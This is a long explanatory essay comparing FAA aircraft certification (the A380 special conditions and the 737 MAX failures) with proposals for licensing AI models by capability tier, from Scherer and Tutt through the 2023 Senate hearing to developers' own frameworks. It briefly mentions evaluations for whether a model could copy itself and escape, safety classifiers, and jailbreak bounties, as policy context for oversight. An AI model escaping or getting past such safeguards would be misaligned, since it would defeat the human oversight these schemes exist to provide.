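# Certifying AI models by capability tier, on the pattern of aircraft certification

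## How aircraft are certified, and what the comparison with AI involves

In aircraft certification, a government regulator examines an aircraft's design, then the factory and each finished aircraft, before the aircraft may carry passengers. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Since 2016, lawyers, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. In the tiered proposals, someone tests an AI model before release and assigns it to a tier based on what it can do, and the developer may release it only under that tier's conditions.

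Under approval regulation, also called pre-deployment approval, a firm may not release a product until a regulator has accepted test evidence about it. Aircraft and medicines are both regulated this way. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws on both and sets out a full certification procedure for AI modelled on the FAA's. Aviation is the closer pattern for tiered schemes because aviation regulators already sort aircraft and their parts into classes with different requirements.

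### From application to type certificate

The central document is the type certificate, which approves a design. A company that wants to build an airliner applies to the FAA and has five years to win approval. Its design must meet Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which sets the standards for what the FAA calls transport category aeroplanes. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a policy notice signed in March 2026, describes the certification plan that normally comes with the application. The plan contains a proposed certification basis, a checklist of how the applicant intends to show compliance, and a schedule of milestones. At each milestone, the FAA and the applicant review the design again and decide whether anything has changed enough to alter the requirements.

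The certification basis is the agreed list of requirements that a particular design must meet. Most come directly from Part 25 and are very specific. *Certified Safe* gives two examples. A two-engine aeroplane must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent during take-off, from 400 feet above the runway. Each emergency lighting unit must have enough power to provide the required light for ten minutes after an emergency landing. For many of these rules, the FAA also publishes an advisory circular describing a way to show compliance that it will accept, though an applicant may propose another.

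When an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes a special condition, an extra requirement that becomes part of that design's certification basis. *Certified Safe* counts 32 special conditions on the FAA's data sheet for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft in the world. EASA (2023) lists 50 in its own data sheet for the aircraft, including one for an optional shower and one, for lithium batteries, that took effect years after the first A380 entered service. By EASA's classification, most concern novel features, a few concern unusual uses, and the rest address dangers revealed by experience with other aircraft.

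One of the A380's conditions shows how the method works. All the escape slides on the upper deck, and one pair on the main deck, sit in unpressurised compartments, where they become extremely cold on every flight. The FAA (2006) explained that in earlier programmes it had treated extreme cold and strong wind as independent hazards, and the maker tested a slide in the cold and separately in a 25-knot wind at ordinary temperature. A few older aircraft had slides in unpressurised compartments, but only one pair each, in a position where wind mattered less. On the A380, half of the escape systems faced both hazards at once, so the FAA required Airbus to show that they would work in a 25-knot wind after the extreme cold of a long flight. When the FAA published a draft of the condition a year earlier, the Airline Pilots Association asked it to add checks for repeated cycles of cold and altitude,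 heat, humidity and driven rain. The FAA replied that an existing rule already required those checks.

Another condition covered the stairs between the two decks, including the strength of the lighting and a handrail that both small women and large men could use. Airbus applied to the FAA for certification in August 1998 and asked for seven years to complete it instead of five, citing the number of new features. The FAA issued its conditions on slides and stairs in August 2006, and EASA certified the first models that December.

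Once the applicant and the FAA have settled the certification basis, the applicant carries out the tests. Ground tests load the structure and expose the aircraft to extreme conditions, and flight tests cover a wide range of situations. Engineering analyses and inspections supply the rest of the evidence. Under the law, the applicant *shows* compliance and the FAA *finds* it. If the FAA finds compliance and sees no unsafe feature in the design, the applicant has a right to the certificate. The certificate covers the design, its operating limits and any other conditions on its use.

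### The factory, the single aircraft and the years in service

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, but not a factory's ability to build it. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule that grew out of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, describes the two approvals that follow. For a production certificate, the manufacturer must prove that it can build the approved design repeatedly. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues after finding that it matches the design and is in a condition for safe operation. An aircraft with an approved design can still be assembled wrongly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight because it was missing bolts, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

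A manufacturer's duties continue after delivery, and the approved design can keep changing for as long as the aircraft is in service. In 1969 the FAA observed that only airlines had to report defects, although manufacturers had the expertise to judge how serious they were. It later required manufacturers to report them too, and they now have 24 hours, or until the end of the next business day, to do so. If the FAA decides that a design change is necessary to correct an unsafe condition, the manufacturer must propose one. The FAA can then make the change compulsory for aircraft already in service through a legally binding order called an airworthiness directive.

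### Aviation's own tiers

The FAA has separate rulebooks for separate classes of aircraft. Part 25 covers airliners, Part 23 covers small aeroplanes, and Parts 27 and 29 cover smaller and larger helicopters. Part 23 has four certification levels based on seating. Level 1 is for aeroplanes that carry at most one passenger, Level 2 for two to six, Level 3 for seven to nine, and Level 4 for ten to nineteen. Some requirements are stricter for aeroplanes that carry more people. "Airworthiness rating" is an informal phrase and not a term in this system, because in aviation pilots hold ratings, while an aircraft either has a certificate for its class or does not.

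The systems inside a large aircraft are sorted more finely, by how severe the effect of a failure would be. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. A catastrophic failure, one that could cause the loss of the aircraft, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that model. The FAA defines this as less than one event in a billion flight hours. Aviation software has its own levels, A to E, set out in DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. The software levels correspond to the severity of failure as follows.

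| Effect of a failure | Highest likelihood per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | no limit for airliners | D |
| No effect on safety | no limit | E |

Test flights can't confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. Applicants instead estimate how often each component fails, then combine the estimates in a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures could lead to a disaster. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both will fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, but only if their failures are independent.

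Failure-rate calculations do not suit software well, because software does not wear out and a mistake in it is present in every copy. Under DO-178C, developers therefore provide evidence of how they specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the code, rather than a failure rate for the program. The standard has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. An AI model is also software, and it is disputed whether testing could ever show such a low failure rate for one.

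The number of deaths in American commercial aviation is a poor measure of how well type certification works. *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, cited only two deaths since 2010, at more than ten million flights a year. That count is now out of date. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. But the collision happened in crowded airspace and did not begin with a fault in the airliner's design. The American count also leaves out the worst recent failure of design approval, because the aircraft belonged to foreign airlines.

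### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian carrier Lion Air crashed after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after take-off, killing 157. The FAA had approved the model in 2017 by amending the type certificate of the much older 737, so the MAX was legally a variant rather than a new design.

The variant had larger engines in a new position, which affected how the aeroplane handled. To bring the handling back within FAA standards, Boeing added a flight-control software function, the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In both accidents, MCAS activated repeatedly because one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow gave a false reading. The crews also faced a continuous stall warning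 and conflicting displays of speed and altitude. In the Ethiopian aircraft, the automatic throttle also stopped working, leaving the engines at take-off power and making the aeroplane harder to control as it gained speed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the Transportation Department's inspector general, a panel of foreign aviation authorities and committees of both houses of Congress then investigated, and the FAA summarised their findings. During development, Boeing had increased the amount by which MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees. It had also allowed MCAS to act at fairly low altitude and speed, rather than only at high altitude. Boeing did not adequately disclose these changes to the FAA, and its safety assessments considered only a single activation of MCAS, not repeated ones. The investigators also concluded that Boeing should have classed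 an MCAS failure as catastrophic, because the system could depend on a single sensor, and analysed it with the rigour that class demands. The one-in-a-billion rule was in force throughout, but it did not apply to MCAS because Boeing had put the system in too low a class.

The investigators also examined who had checked the certification work. The law lets the FAA delegate parts of certification to private individuals and organisations. An organisation that holds an organization designation authorization (ODA) can find on the FAA's behalf that a design complies. Nearly every American company with a type certificate for a transport aeroplane holds one; the FAA names Lockheed Martin as the exception. An applicant may therefore submit its safety assessment to a unit inside its own company. Boeing had such a unit, and the FAA had delegated some of the certification work on the MAX to it. Delegation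 makes sense because the maker knows the aircraft best, but the MAX showed the harm that can result when that knowledge does not reach the regulator.

The FAA grounded the aircraft for about twenty months, then issued an airworthiness directive requiring changes to the MCAS software and to crew procedures. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One section requires makers of transport aeroplanes to give the FAA five kinds of safety-critical information. Two closely fit MCAS: details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and any handling fault that would break the rules if software did not correct it. The others concern autopilots and automatic throttles, failures with hazardous or catastrophic results, and the safety assessments of the systems involved. Under the FAA's 2024 proposal, applicants would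 have to send all of this to the agency itself, never to a delegate, and would have three business days to report a change that materially affects it.

This reform has moved slowly. In March 2026, more than five years after the Act, the FAA again extended its interim policy on disclosure, and the permanent rule was still unfinished. The policy is guidance and is not legally binding. Closer scrutiny of Boeing has also slowed certification. *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that two further variants, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still awaiting approval in June 2026. Boeing had hoped to have the MAX 7 certified in 2022.

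### Rules that trail designs

Special conditions let a regulator deal with novelty before it has rewritten the rules, but they accumulate. The FAA numbers those for transport aeroplanes in sequence, and the A380 slide condition of August 2006 was number 329. By March 2026, the number had reached 887 with the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for several Textron business jets. That condition covered a rechargeable lithium battery in the emergency lighting, though such batteries were no longer unusual by then; EASA's A380 list alone has two conditions on them. Other conditions from the same year cover newer kinds of features. In January the FAA wrote conditions for an electric aircraft engine from ZeroAvia. In June the Federal Register (2026) published a set for a modified Boeing 757 whose electronics, previously isolated, would be open to outside networks.

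On 26 June 2026 the FAA proposed to write some of the common exceptions into Part 25. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, quotes its aim of "codifying frequently issued exemptions and special conditions". The changes cover details such as cabin layouts, lavatory fire protection, medical stretchers and controls for reverse thrust, and several of them bring the American rules closer to the European ones. The FAA expects certification to become cheaper and quicker with no loss of safety, but it is forecasting the effects of its own proposal, and manufacturers stand to gain from the change, as Shepardson notes. The FAA later extended the deadline for public comments to 24 September, according to its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* list.

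The FAA took more than 20 years to update its rule for classifying failures. A committee of experts had drafted a better scheme, which separates "hazardous" failures from "major" ones, and the FAA had accepted it case by case since 2001. Until the FAA changed the rule in August 2024, each applicant who used the scheme needed a separate finding that it was as safe as the written rule. Aircraft makers can tolerate a delay that long because a new airliner takes most of a decade to develop, but AI developers replace their models in months.

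### Carrying the idea over to AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it before training starts, so it is a convenient stand-in for capability before the model can be tested.

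A capability evaluation is such a test, and it measures what a model *can* do rather than what it usually does. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a practice computer network or find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, trying different instructions and tools to get its best performance. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stricter requirements begin to apply. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A capability tier is the band between two thresholds, with its own requirements for testing, security and release. Many of these requirements concern safeguards, which limit what users can get from a model or protect it from theft. From here on, a certificate applies to a model, and a licence to a company or an evaluator.

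The comparison with aircraft is inexact in two ways. First, aviation's tiers are based on how many people are at risk and how much harm a failure would do, whereas capability tiers are based on what a model can do. An airliner is dangerous when something in it goes wrong, but a capable model can be dangerous when it works perfectly and does what a malicious user asks, which no fault tree would reveal. Second, copies of a model are identical, so AI certification has much less need for equivalents of the production certificate and the certificate issued to each aircraft. But a developer can retrain a released model or give it new tools within days, so the rules for certifying changes matter far more than they do in aviation.

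Any scheme for certifying models has to specify who runs the tests. This could be the developer, the regulator or an independent evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's own results. In aviation, applicants produce most of the evidence and often employ the people who accept it, so aviation is not a pure example of outside testing.

An AI certification scheme must also set the thresholds between tiers. Part 23 can use seat counts, and Part 25 can refer to a failure rate that engineers have argued over for decades. A threshold for AI has to describe an ability in words, and someone then has to decide which test results show that a model has it.

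A rating also has to stay current. MCAS grew more than fourfold in strength between its early design and the finished aircraft, and the safety case was not revised to match. An AI model's rating would be updated through recertification, a new decision on its tier after the model, its uses or the tests have changed. Deciding which changes should trigger recertification is difficult when a developer may make several in a month.

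## 2016 to 2023: from certifying algorithms to licensing the most capable models

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed one of the earliest detailed plans for certifying AI. A federal agency would certify systems, and uncertified ones could still be sold but would carry greater liability. The maker of a certified system would owe damages only if the victim proved negligence, a failure to take reasonable care in designing, building or operating it. The maker of an uncertified system would face strict liability, under which the victim need only show that the system caused the harm. The victim could also collect the full sum from any company in the chain, from the developer to the operator, and that company would have to recover the others' shares itself. Buyers would therefore have a reason to ask for certified products.

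To get a certificate, a developer would test the system under the agency's rules and hand over the results, the complete source code and a description of every environment used for testing. Agency staff would then run their own tests and judge the system against published standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm, how well the system's goals match human interests, and the means of keeping it under human control. Developers would not face strict liability for harm during testing, but they would have to test in a closed environment. Scherer suggested that the rules might forbid networked computers, access to a 3-D printer, or hardware above a set level of computing power.

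Scherer also considered what happens when a certified system changes. A certificate could be limited to certain settings, and new versions would have a faster route to approval, perhaps modelled on the one for generic drugs. A maker could lose its limited liability by selling to a retailer without a contract forbidding modifications. If the parties to a lawsuit disagreed about whether the system still matched its certified version, the court would hold a hearing to find the point at which it had diverged. Only companies responsible for the system before that point would keep their limited liability.

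Scherer chose liability over a ban because an agency with the power to forbid systems could stifle innovation. But a lawsuit deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, so the scheme is weakest against the largest disasters. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, a system like drug approval might be necessary.

### Tutt's scale of algorithms

Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a new agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). It would be modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. Under the proposal, nobody could sell or distribute certain algorithms until the agency accepted evidence that they were safe and effective for their intended use, and that the maker had taken adequate steps against misuse. Tutt suggested a scale of complexity to keep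 most software out of the process.

| Type | Nickname | Defining feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully determined in advance, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Has emergent properties that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
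| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

The agency would examine only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types of algorithm. It would also set performance standards for particular jobs. In one of Tutt's examples, a self-driving car would have to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles, figures taken from human drivers' record in 2012. Approval could carry conditions. The agency might clear a cruise-control algorithm for motorways only and penalise anyone who marketed it for city streets.

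Tutt based his case for acting early on the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent without testing it for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The following year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. Congress tightened the rules on clinical trials after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Tutt expected algorithms to follow the same pattern, with regulation coming only after a disaster, unless Congress acted first.

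Types 0 to 2 on Tutt's scale depend on how well people can predict an algorithm, while Types 3 and 4 depend on what it can do. Scherer distinguished only between certified and uncertified systems, but shared Tutt's concern about unpredictability. One of his examples was C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer samples and found, to pathologists' surprise, that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide to the patient's prognosis than the cancer cells were. A system that can make unexpected discoveries can also cause harm its designers did not expect, and a court might then decide that the harm was unforeseeable and hold nobody liable.

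This focus made sense when each AI system did one job. The danger was that the system would do that job badly in unforeseen ways, and a regulator could compare its performance with that of people doing the same work. But predictability is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. A film recommender may be a black box and still be harmless, as Tutt recognised by making danger a separate consideration. A model that reliably gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is predictable and dangerous. Tutt's scale also has no step between an ordinary black box and human-level intelligence, so a program that labels photographs and a language model that helps to design a virus could both be Type 2. A general-purpose model has no single job, so regulators have no equivalent of accidents per mile by which to judge it.

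### The Senate hearing of May 2023

By 2023 general-purpose models were in wide use. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and on 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate subcommittee with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman asked for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Each model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would check that it met the standards.

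Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to make a model, though the threshold would have to change and could fall as algorithms became more efficient. A US executive order that October used training compute to set a reporting requirement. Altman preferred a line based on capability, which he said would be harder to draw but more accurate. Asked for examples, he named two abilities: manipulating a person's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents. The first would be harder to use as a legal test, because advertisements and political speeches also influence beliefs and Altman did not say how much influence would be too much. For the second, an evaluator could at least ask specialists whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

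He did not think existing models needed licences. He wanted the scheme to apply to later systems, as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, and to exempt start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects.

Marcus also wanted a review before release, but with a different trigger, since his main concern was products reaching something like 100 million people without outside examination. As with a new drug, the developer would have to make a safety case, which is a documented argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. A monitoring agency would then follow the product in use and could order it withdrawn. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that outsiders had built within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT. It gave a language model access to the internet and to source code, and Marcus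 thought an agency should have asked about the cybersecurity risks first. Auto-GPT is a difficult case for any licensing scheme because the new risk came from tools that other people had added to an existing model.

Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM favoured "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as elections, and no regulation of the technology itself. Existing regulators could enforce such rules in their own fields. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Her objection explains much of the appeal of capability thresholds, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses before release but can test some of its abilities. Regulating uses still works better for harms such as biased hiring, which depend on where an employer applies a system and can come from a very weak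 one.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed Altman's call a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page outline for a law on 7 September 2023, archived by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). An independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

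The framework therefore covered both capable models and risky uses, and it set the capability threshold much lower than Altman had. It included GPT-4, which was already on sale, while Altman had told the senators that models like GPT-4 did not need a licence. The framework would also license the company rather than each model. It required developers to have a testing programme, but it did not specify any test that a model must pass or require the oversight body to approve each release. In aviation terms, this was closer to approving a manufacturer than to issuing a type certificate.

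The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed licences for models like GPT-4 and described the required safety practices as common sense. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, observed that the government would have to define the key elements of the scheme before licensing AI developers. The framework's term "sophisticated" is not a threshold that an engineer could test. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, but the framework never became law.

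### Defining a frontier model

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 between the hearing and the framework, made the fullest argument for regulating by capability. The paper, by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its authors came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

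"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation would fall short. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may find them only after release. Developers do not know how to make a released model reliably refuse harmful requests. Models also spread easily, because anyone who obtains the weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy. It is therefore risky to act only after harm occurs, as a court does, because by then it may be impossible to recall the model.

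The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to government, and enforcement. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release, let outsiders examine the model, and use the results to decide whether to release it freely, restrict it or hold it back. They would keep monitoring for new information afterwards. To enforce the standards, a government might empower a supervisory authority to punish violations, or it might require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps also to develop one. A licence to develop goes further than anything in aircraft certification, where a company may build a prototype before it has a type certificate. The paper's reason for going further was that developers can lose control of a dangerous model, or have it stolen, before they release it.

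Their definition covers models that *could* have dangerous abilities, so a regulator must apply it before testing. They suggested training compute as a simple first filter, which means that even the leading argument for capability thresholds started with a measure other than capability.

### Certifying countries

A national licence does not bind foreign developers. At the hearing, Altman and Marcus both supported an international body. On 22 May, OpenAI called for an authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their release. The law firm Pillsbury compared the proposed authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

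Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023). They based it partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. ICAO audits governments to see whether they supervise aviation properly, but does not certify airlines or aircraft. The equivalent body for AI would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, while each government would continue to regulate its own developers. The shared standards would set the capability line, and a country could be stricter at home.

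Trade restrictions would put pressure on governments to meet the standard. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to sell such a jurisdiction the specialised chips needed to train large models. If a government failed its audit, its own exporters and AI companies would complain, and the quickest way to satisfy them would be to meet the standard. The FAA already applies similar pressure in aviation. It assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and when one falls short, airlines from that regulator's country cannot add new services to the United States.

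A ban is harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft. An aircraft from a country with poor oversight is easy to identify when it arrives, but a customs officer cannot see whether an uncertified model helped to design a car part or write the software inside it. The threat of a ban also works only if the largest markets take part. If a major AI power stayed out and other countries depended too heavily on trade with it to stop, the ban would fall mainly on small states. Chip controls are easier to enforce, because few companies make the most advanced chips. The plan covers only civilian AI, not military models.

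### Whether licensing could work

Within a month of the hearing, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed the idea. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023) argued that a licence prevents misuse only if malicious users cannot get a capable model elsewhere. The methods were largely public, the cost of training was falling, and people were already sharing the weights of capable models online. Stopping unlicensed development would therefore require far more surveillance than a normal permit system. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. They preferred to strengthen the systems that attackers target, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

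Altman had already given partial answers to both objections. At the hearing he said that competitive chips were limited in number and that their supply chain gave the United States leverage. He also saw some benefit in having only a few companies to watch, since very few could build models at the leading edge. The first answer works well for the newest models but poorly for older ones, because falling costs let a developer without a licence reproduce an earlier level of ability. Licensing therefore delays the spread of a dangerous capability but doesn't prevent it. The delay is useful if people spend it building the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, so the two approaches are less opposed than the title of their essay suggests. In his second answer, Altman accepted the concentration they warned about.

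In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (November 2023), Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues asked whether a government could carry out such a scheme. They examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing, and found the same obstacles in all of them. It was unclear which part of government should be in charge, or how to keep the scope from expanding to cover ordinary software. Experts also did not agree on how to turn words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" into a measurable pass mark. The paper also warned of mismatch, where a rule does not address the harm that prompted it. For example, a licence for large models would do little about a landlord's biased screening program. In a July 2023 paper, NAIAC, the committee that advises the US president on AI, likewise described matching intervention to harm as a mainstay of regulatory analysis.

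Some of these difficulties come from a lack of capacity, which an agency can acquire. Tutt had argued that one central agency could attract better experts than fifty states or ten separate regulators. But Blumenthal, who had spent two decades as Connecticut's attorney general, warned that without money and scientific expertise an agency would be no match for the companies' own scientists, and he counted five regulatory failures for every success. The lack of agreed measurements is a harder problem, because an agency cannot hire people who know the right pass mark if nobody does. An earlier law article, *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, had similarly argued that AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability, along with its developers' incentives, would limit the use of Tutt's proposed "FDA for algorithms".

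### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Hawley told the witnesses that this usually happened. Companies can influence officials who depend on them for information or expect to work for them later. Large companies can also gain from the rules themselves, if smaller firms cannot afford to comply. Marcus raised this second danger at the hearing, describing a regime that achieved little except to "keep out the little players". Altman agreed that the burden should fall on companies such as OpenAI and Google.

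A high capability threshold helps to protect small companies, but it can give the licensed companies more influence over the regulator. If only three or four companies need licences, almost everyone who understands the models well works for one of them, and the regulator can find few staff or advisers elsewhere. Even an experienced regulator can come to depend on the company it regulates, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing's own employees during the certification of the 737 MAX.

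The remedies proposed in 2023 for regulatory capture differed considerably. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would impose strong conflict-of-interest rules on the oversight body's staff. At the hearing, Hawley had suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead, because a company cannot capture every court. But lawsuits come after the harm, and Tutt had argued that they would be too slow for algorithms. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) wanted governments to make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. Tutt had accepted the risk of capture because he thought dividing authority among many agencies would more likely produce incoherence and inaction. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA whose work Tutt had drawn on, returned to the comparison with drug approval in a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell.

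Altman later moved away from licensing. In May 2024, he said on the *All-In* podcast that he was worried about regulatory overreach, though he still favoured an international agency to oversee safety testing of the most powerful systems. On 8 May 2025, almost two years after his first appearance, he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style process of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The licence Altman had proposed in 2023 was narrower than the process Cruz described, because it would have applied only to future systems above a high threshold, but it too would have required a company to satisfy the government before releasing a model.

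## 2023 to 2026: capability levels that developers set for themselves

While Congress debated licences without enacting a licensing law, the leading developers wrote tier systems for their own models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three contain if-then commitments, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place before it goes further with a model that reaches a stated level of ability. The companies adopted the frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

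Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the American scheme for laboratories that handle microbes. Those levels run from BSL-1, for harmless organisms, to BSL-4, for viruses such as Ebola. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could give some dangerous information, but either unreliably or only what a search engine would also find. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

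Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which describe a laboratory's precautions rather than the microbes it handles. At first, Anthropic used "ASL" for both the model and its safeguards. In October 2024 it restricted the term to safeguards and wrote separate capability thresholds for when a model needed those safeguards. It could then apply stricter safeguards to one dangerous ability without moving the whole model into a higher class.

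OpenAI's first framework graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of several risk areas. Its April 2025 revision kept only High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. At each one, a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it.

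### The thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for biological weapons. Google DeepMind groups these with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the other two group them with chemical weapons. The Anthropic row below comes from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and "CB" is its abbreviation for chemical and biological.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
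|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a non-novel weapon | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
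| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale | None |

Each threshold depends on a comparison with what people could do without the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because each new model is only a little more helpful than the last. If companies compared every model with its predecessor, they might never find one that reaches the threshold.

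No company relies on a single test score. Companies usually start with quick automated tests, such as questions about laboratory methods or about why an experiment failed. If a model scores high enough, OpenAI follows up with slower "deep dives", which may involve outside specialists. Google DeepMind sets an early-warning line below the real threshold to give itself time to prepare. Anthropic also runs uplift trials, in which some participants attempt part of a task with the model and others without it. Researchers disagree about how well any of these tests measure real danger.

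Company executives make the final decision in all three systems. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then rule on it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its risks with those that competitors already impose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations to senior leaders, and a board committee oversees them. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before release. In the FAA's terms, each developer both shows compliance and makes the finding that it has complied. Boeing's certification unit, by contrast, acted under powers that the FAA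 had delegated and could withdraw.

The safeguards at the lower threshold are similar across the companies. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions, and has security controls to prevent theft of the weights.

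The companies' promises differ much more at the higher threshold. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share its findings with policymakers. Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth of five levels set by the research organisation RAND, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

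### The first models to reach the lines

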